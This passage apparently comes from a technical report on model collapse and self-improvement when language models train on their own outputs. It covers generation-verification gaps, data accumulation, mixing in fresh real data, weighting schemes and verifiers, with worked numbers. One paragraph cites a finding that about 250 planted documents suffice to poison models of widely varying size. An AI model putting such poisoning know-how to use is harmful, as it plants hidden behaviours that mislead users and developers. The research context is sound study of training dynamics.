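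*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) develops this idea into a theory in which self-improvement without feedback means preferring models whose answers in different contexts can be predicted from one another, and so have a shorter joint description. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) treats self-improvement as a search for a nearby model that meets consistency requirements. It also shows that one natural method, which guards against the worst case, cannot guarantee improvement in general.

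Consistency helps only if the model's correct beliefs outweigh its mistakes. If the two starting probabilities were 0.6 and 0.1, the shared value would be 0.35, and the vote would now be wrong on both questions.

### Recognising better answers than the model produces

A model may also be better at recognising good answers than at producing them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of a model's answers after it filters them, minus their accuracy before. Suppose 40% of the answers are correct, and the model accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Then 0.32/(0.32 + 0.18) = 64% of the accepted answers are correct, so the gap is 24 percentage points. If the model accepted correct and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero however strict the filter was.

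Song and colleagues measured the gap in models from several families, with 128 answers per question. The smallest models had almost no gap on maths problems, even though they could solve some of them. With some ways of asking for a judgement, the gap relative to the remaining room for improvement grew steadily with pretraining compute. On small Sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen-2 model from 9% to 26% but did not help the three smaller ones. So even when a task is easy to check in principle, there is a gap only if the model can carry out the check.

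On trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point in every model, which may be because judging a fact requires the same memory as stating it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) disputes that facts in general show no gap, and attributes the earlier result to how thoroughly the training data covered the facts tested. It also notes that on some other tasks, models produce good answers more reliably than they recognise them, in which case filtering would help little.

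*Self-Verified Distillation* had Qwen3-4B put each of its answers through three kinds of check, five times each, and trained it on the answers that passed every time. Accuracy rose from 59.3% to 69.3% on AIME 2026 and from 50.8% to 60.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions. Replacing these checks with a single prompt asking whether the answer was correct, also repeated five times, produced a little over half the average gain in maths. The researchers used labelled validation problems to choose which trained version to keep, so the process used some outside information.

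Applying the same checks to the original model's answers at test time, without any training, gave 68.0% on AIME 2026 but needed up to 168 model calls per problem. The trained model scored close to that with a single call, which suggests that most of the gain came from training the model to give, on its first try, the kind of answer the checks would have selected.

### Where the gains stop

If training on its own predictions helps a model because it can filter out errors it detects, the gains should run out once it has learned to avoid those errors. Suppose 40% of its answers are correct, 40% contain mistakes it always detects, and 20% contain mistakes it never detects. After one round of perfect training on the accepted answers, accuracy is 67%. The other third of its answers contain mistakes that pass the filter, so further rounds change nothing.

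Song and colleagues found a similar pattern in four Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. On grade-school maths, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate in every model. Pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k, as it did under reinforcement learning with an answer key. The filter may have rejected rare correct answers along with the mistakes. In the two smaller models, part of the first round's improvement came from learning the required answer format, so accuracy alone would have overstated the value of the model's judgement. These models are several years old, and the gap might last longer in newer ones.

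Training a model directly to check its own answers could restore the gap between how well it checks answers and how well it produces them. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to solve problems did not improve its ability to check its own solutions by a similar amount. But training only on checking improved problem-solving about as much as training on solving did, and the resulting models reached their answers with much shorter reasoning.

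A filter that does not depend on the model's judgement can also keep working for longer. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) trained a code-writing model only on those of its own programs that launched cleanly. At the start, 8.8% of the model's programs launched cleanly on types of task it had not trained on. Gains accumulated over three rounds, and the final model beat the original on all 25 held-out tasks. A program that launches can still do the wrong thing, but a measure that the filter did not use also improved. In experiments that varied the share of accepted programs that were correct from 25% to 100%, the improvement grew roughly in proportion to that share.

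## How much outside data stops the drift

A filter chooses among the model's own outputs, but developers can also add data from outside. The effect depends on what they do with the old data. If they replace it, each round's training set contains only new samples from the latest model. If they mix, the set also contains fresh real data collected for that round. If they accumulate, they keep the original real data and every synthetic batch since, so the training set grows each round.

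Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that earlier work on collapse largely assumed that new data replace old data, although data on the web arguably accumulate. They compared the two rules in the regression loop with fresh label noise in every round. Under accumulation, the batch added in round i makes up 1/i of the training set, so its noise affects the fitted coefficients with weight 1/i and adds to the squared error in proportion to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the expected error is at most about 64% higher than the first model's.

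The table uses ten coefficients, 111 examples per round and label noise with variance 1, as in the regression example at the start of the report. The mixing row is an estimate from the one-number model with r = 0.9.

| Data rule | Squared error after 10 fits | After 100 fits | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 1.0 | 10 | infinite |
| Replace, with a synthetic set that grows by 111 each round | 0.29 | 0.52 | infinite |
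| Mix in 10% fresh real data | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Accumulate | 0.155 | 0.163 | 0.164 |

The second and fourth rows use equally large training sets, so the difference between them comes from keeping the old data.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same ranking in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, trained on a collection of simple children's stories. Loss on held-out stories rose from round to round when synthetic data replaced the earlier data, and stayed level or fell when it was added to the earlier data. When they replaced the data but let the synthetic set grow to the same size as the accumulated set, the loss still rose, but more slowly. Accumulation was less effective for a face-image generator. Its error rose slowly, and the faces lost details such as glasses.

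Training on everything ever collected takes more and more compute. Kazdan et al. (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, kept all the data but trained each model on a fixed-size subset, and the test loss worsened slowly. This is expected because after t rounds only about 1/t of a random subset is original data.

Accumulation preserves the information in the first dataset but adds none. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, prove a general version of this for convex losses. For any method of fitting the second model, averaging the result over the randomness in the synthetic data gives an estimate that depends only on the original data and is at least as accurate as the second model. Refitting can still beat a poor first fit, as it did in the ridge regression example, but some direct fit to the original data would have done as well.

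### Fresh data as a restoring force

Fresh real data pull the model back towards the real distribution in every round. In the one-number model, if a share α of the data is real, the feedback factor is r = 1 − α. Sampling noise pushes the model away from the real distribution, and Gilestro calculates where the two effects balance.

In each round, n samples come from the current model and m from the real distribution, and the next model reproduces the shares in the pool exactly. As before, D is the chance that two answers from the model differ, and D* is the same chance for the real distribution. Two answers from the new model now copy the same sample with probability 1/(n + m). They copy two separate inherited samples with probability n(n − 1)/(n + m)², and then they differ with probability D. In all other cases at least one of the copied samples is real, and the answers differ with probability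 D* on average over runs. At equilibrium D no longer changes, so

D/D* = m(2n + m − 1)/(n + 2nm + m²).

When m is small compared with n, this is close to 2m/(2m + 1). Each round, drift removes about 1/n of D and the fresh samples close about 2m/n of the gap between D and D*, so n cancels when the two effects balance.

| Real samples per round, m | Diversity kept, n = 200 | Diversity kept, n = 20,000 | Rounds to close half the gap to equilibrium, n = 200 | Same, n = 20,000 |
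|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 46 | 4,600 |
| 10 | 95% | 95% | 7 | 660 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 99.5% | under 1 | 69 |

Ten real samples preserve as much diversity in a pool of 20,000 (0.05%) as in a pool of 200 (5%), though the larger pool takes longer to reach equilibrium. Conservation biologists use a similar rule of thumb, one migrant per generation, which is also a count rather than a percentage. The curve has no threshold at which a loop becomes safe, so recommending a share of real data means choosing how much diversity to keep.

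The inherited samples help here because they carry information from earlier real batches. If n is large, the expected squared error of the model's probabilities settles at D*/(2m + 1), about half the error of a model fitted only to the latest m real samples. Fitting directly to all the real samples, if they can be stored, does better still, with an error of D*/(tm) after t rounds.

The count rule applies to sampling noise. Systematic error depends on the share of real data, α, because in the one-number model a bias of b per round builds up to b/(1 − r) = b/α. With b = 0.001, ten real samples limit the deviation to about 0.02 when n = 200, but to about 2 when n = 20,000. This may be why Gilestro's trained networks behaved differently from the exact model. In a recurrent network, the distance from the truth kept falling as the real share rose to 40%, whereas diversity in the exact model levelled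 off by the time the real share reached a few per cent.

### Rare items need a larger budget

A loop can keep 95% of D and still lose most of the rare answers. An item with frequency p appears at least once among m real samples with probability about 1 − e^(−mp). With m = 1/p real samples per round, the item therefore appears in only 63% of rounds. Raising that to 95% takes 3/p samples, or 30,000 per round for an item that occurs once in 10,000.

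An item missing from the latest real batch may survive for a while in the inherited samples, as rare words did in Le's experiments. But an item that arrives as a single copy has about a 37% chance of being absent from the next sample, so Gilestro treats 1/p as a minimum for the amount of outside data. The amount needed also depends on the rarest item the developer wants to keep, and measuring total diversity doesn't identify that item.

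A fixed number of real samples preserves more of a topic's rare items when all the samples come from that topic. Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics and allocated the same number of real samples in two ways. Drawing them all from one topic kept about half of that topic's rare items, while spreading them over all ten kept 7%. A developer who wants to preserve a model's knowledge of a minor language should therefore collect text in that language rather than add general text, which would contain very little of it.

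Gilestro compares this with data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents to teach a model some behaviour. About 250 documents were enough in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on about twenty times more text. There too, the number of documents predicted the effect better than their share of the training data. The parallel is suggestive at best, because learning a planted behaviour is a different process from retaining a rare one.

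### Results that seem to conflict

Published results on mixed data can look contradictory. Borkar proves that any steady outside source, however small, changes the long-run outcome. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves that gradually decreasing the share of real data inevitably fails, while Zenil and colleagues show that a share that shrinks to zero can be enough. Accumulating data keeps the error bounded even though the real share vanishes. Yet Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, found that as little as 1% synthetic data can stop larger datasets from helping.

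| Result | Data rule | Sample size | What it measures | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borkar | Mix, constant real share | Fixed | Long-run distribution of the model | No permanent collapse |
| *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* | Mix, falling real share | Apparently fixed | Information loss in a normal distribution | Fails eventually |
| Zenil and colleagues | Mix, falling real share | Grows | Squared error of probabilities | Error goes to zero |
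| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Accumulate, real data only at the start | Same number added each round | Squared prediction error | Error stays bounded |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | One round, fixed synthetic share | Grows without limit | Squared prediction error | Error levels off above zero |

In Borkar's result, the model's distribution matches the real one only on average over time. It keeps fluctuating, and any single model is noisier than a sample of real data would be. If a model is refitted to 200 samples each round and one real sample arrives every ten rounds on average, the loop keeps only about 17% of the original diversity. The model can always recover a lost answer, but it is nearly collapsed most of the time.

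The two results on falling shares differ in how many real samples arrive. Zenil and colleagues require the number of real samples per round, which is the sample size times the share, to grow without limit even as the share falls. They also require the shares to add up to infinity, which removes the original error. If the share in round t is 1/(t + 2), starting from t = 0, 1/(t + 1) of the original error remains after t rounds. If the share is 1/(t + 2)², the sum is finite and half of the original error remains forever.

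If the sample size is fixed, a falling share of real data leaves fewer real samples each round, too few to offset the sampling noise. The table uses a share of 1/(t + 2) and a model that refits exactly to the pool.

| Rounds | Diversity lost, 1,000 samples every round | Diversity lost, (t + 2)² samples in round t |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 82% | 0.01% |

The growing schedule uses about 500,000 real samples in the first thousand rounds, so a vanishing share can still be a lot of data. The fixed schedule uses about 6,500, which would have limited the loss to 7% if spread evenly over the thousand rounds. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves the same ranking for normal distributions, where a constant share always works better than a falling one if the total amount of real data is equal.

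### Why a little synthetic data can stop progress

Dohmatob and colleagues study a single round of regression in which the synthetic labels come from a slightly wrong model. Let p₂ be the synthetic share, c² the average squared difference between the wrong model's predictions and the true ones, d the number of features and n the total number of examples. When n is much larger than d, the expected error is about

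σ²d/n + p₂²c².

Adding data shrinks the first term but not the second. When d = 100, σ² = 1 and c² = 1, a 1% share of synthetic data in 10,000 examples raises the error from 0.01 to 0.0101, a negligible increase. With a million examples, the same share doubles the error from 0.0001 to 0.0002, and adding more data beyond that hardly helps. A small share of synthetic data therefore does noticeable harm only when the model is otherwise very accurate.

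The second term is a systematic error, since every synthetic example comes from the same wrong model. The generator can improve too if each round adds fresh data and each model produces the next round's synthetic data. This round's error then becomes the next round's c², so each round multiplies the old error by about p₂². Even with 90% synthetic data, the original mismatch is almost gone after 50 rounds, and the error settles at about 5.3 times σ²d/n, which falls as n grows.

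Bakshi and Chakraborty derive the corresponding recursion for a model with discrete answers. If R is the expected squared error of its probabilities, a round with n samples and real share α gives

new R = D*/n + (1 − 1/n)·(1 − α)²·(old R).

For a constant α above zero, R goes to zero if n grows without limit, however slowly. So a fixed share of synthetic data can be harmless in a loop whose generator keeps improving, but it can set a floor on the error if the generator stays equally wrong.

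They also trained small GPT-2 models for ten rounds on film plots. Perplexity rose to tens of thousands with synthetic text alone, even though the synthetic set grew. Perplexity stayed roughly stable when each round had 1,000 fresh plots and a growing number of synthetic ones, as the count rule would suggest. It apparently improved when the number of fresh plots grew in proportion to the training set. The paper gives that proportion as both 25% and 75%, so the correct figure is unclear.

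Evidence for the floor in language models is limited. Dohmatob and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on stories mixed with the output of a similar model. Even moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement from additional data. They expect the loss to level off eventually, but they observed only the slowdown.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found no such damage at foreseeable scales when models trained for one round on natural text mixed with rephrased web text. Newly generated textbook-style data often raised the loss, particularly when the total dataset was small. The formula may explain the difference. A rephrased document keeps most of what a person wrote, so its c² should be small, whereas a generated textbook takes its content from the model.

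### Bounds for diffusion models

Khelifa and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds for diffusion models, the image generators that discount old errors, as described at the start of the report. A diffusion model turns noise into an image step by step, and in every round it makes some error along the way. These errors can cancel out, so the lower bound covers only those still visible in the finished image.

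If the error per round stays above some positive level, the distance from the real distribution cannot go to zero. If the squared errors have a finite sum over all rounds, the distance stays bounded. When the squared error is ε² in every round and a share α of the data is fresh, the discounted total of the squared errors is ε²/(1 − (1 − α)²). That is 5.3ε² at 10% fresh data, 1.3ε² at 50% and 1.01ε² at 90%, up to constants that the theory does not determine.

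These results apply only when ε² is small, and the number of samples needed to make it small can grow exponentially with the dimension of the data. Khelifa and colleagues expect the requirement to be milder for images, which vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests. In a test on ten-dimensional data, samples from the model with 10% fresh data had spread out widely after 20 rounds, which shows that drift can make samples too varied as well as too narrow. With 90% fresh data, the samples stayed in place.

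### Weighting real against synthetic data

Developers who can tell real data from synthetic data can weight the two differently. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) studies loops in which each round combines a new real batch with samples from the previous model and then discards the old data, as privacy rules may require.

Estimating a single mean shows how the weights work. Each round has n real samples and k·n synthetic ones, all with variance 1. The new estimate gives weight w to the real average and 1 − w to the synthetic average. Real sampling noise contributes w²/n to the squared error and synthetic sampling noise contributes (1 − w)²/(kn). The old error carries over with weight (1 − w)². In the long run the squared error is

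[w² + (1 − w)²/k]/[n·(1 − (1 − w)²)].

The best weight w satisfies k·w² = 1 − w. For equal amounts of real and synthetic data, this gives w ≈ 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. He et al. find the same value for normal distributions, a broad class of regression models and nonparametric estimation.

| Synthetic samples per real sample, k | Best weight on real data | Squared error at the best weight | Squared error with all samples weighted equally |
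|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/n | 1/n |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62/n | 0.67/n |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.27/n | 0.52/n |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.095/n | 0.50/n |

With the best weighting, a larger synthetic sample preserves earlier estimates more precisely, so the loop can average over more real batches. This resembles the running average of past model weights in the section on self-distillation. With equal weights, a large synthetic sample outweighs the new real data, and the error never falls below 1/(2n). He et al. prove that pooling the data is always suboptimal and can be arbitrarily inefficient when synthetic data dominate.

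The weight on the real data doesn't have to be exact. With equal amounts of real and synthetic data, any weight between one third and 1 gives a smaller error than discarding the synthetic data. The calculation assumes that the real distribution stays the same and the generator adds no systematic error. If the generator did add one, the low real-data weights in the last two rows would let it build up to several times the amount added each round. Dohmatob and colleagues found that when the generator is wrong in a fixed way and real data are plentiful, the best weight on the synthetic data is close to zero.

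### What a verifier adds

A detector that removes synthetic text can raise the share of real data, but it doesn't add any. Bakshi and Chakraborty calculate how such a filter changes the mixture. Suppose a pool has 100 real and 900 synthetic samples, and the detector keeps 90% of the real ones and 20% of the synthetic ones. The filtered pool has 90 real and 180 synthetic samples, so the real share rises from 10% to 33%. In the one-number model, this cuts the accumulated systematic error from 10b to 3b. But the pool has fewer real samples, and the diversity lost to noise rises slightly, from 0.5% to 0.7%. Detection also gets harder as the model improves, because its output becomes more like real text.

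A verifier selects examples by quality, not by whether they are real or synthetic, and it can bring in outside knowledge even when every training example is synthetic. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses this in linear regression. The verifier has its own estimate of the coefficients and accepts an example if its label is close enough to the one that estimate predicts. Each round of filtering and refitting moves the model closer to the verifier's estimate. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but to the same point.

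Suppose the true coefficient is 0, the verifier's estimate is 0.3 and the model's initial estimate is −1. If each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap between the model's estimate and the verifier's, the model's error falls from 1 to 0.03 in seven rounds, then grows towards 0.3. A developer who stopped measuring after seven rounds would think the verifier was nearly perfect.

Yi and colleagues trained a generator of handwritten digits on 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its own images that a verifier rated most realistic. Its FID, a measure of distance from real images, fell to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. But the verifier had learned from those 60,000 images, so the generator indirectly learned from them too. With verifiers trained on fewer images, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

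A verifier with narrow knowledge can even undo the protection of accumulated data. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, consider a hospital that checks synthetic records against its own patients. Without selection, a new batch has about the same variance as the existing pool. If the hospital keeps only the records closest to its typical patient, every new batch has less variance than the pool. The batch added in round t makes up about 1/t of the data, and these shares add up to infinity, so the original records cannot stop the variance from shrinking toward zero. If each batch has 40% less variance than the pool, the pool's variance falls roughly as t^(−0.4), to 16% of its initial value after 100 rounds and 2.5% after 10,000. Qiao and colleagues reduced the loss of diversity by building a shared reference from several institutions without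 exchanging their raw data.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, propose filtering the model's outputs by its own confidence when real data are scarce. This can limit the error that sampling adds, but it provides no independent estimate to correct the model towards, and the filter's standard changes whenever the model does.

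Zenil and colleagues note that the share of real data does not measure a proof checker's influence. If 1% of a model's attempted proofs are valid, checking 10,000 of them yields about 100 valid proofs, possibly of theorems that nobody had proved before. Fresh samples of human proofs cannot include proofs of such theorems, and they do not show which of the model's own proofs are wrong.

A proof checker cannot supply a method the model never tries, and it accepts all valid methods equally. Suppose a model proves a theorem by one method 70% of the time and by another 30%, and developers refit it exactly to sixteen accepted proofs per round. Half of the variety disappears after about 11 rounds, even though every proof is valid. Adding ten fresh human proofs per round, with the two methods in the same proportions, would preserve 94% of the original variety.
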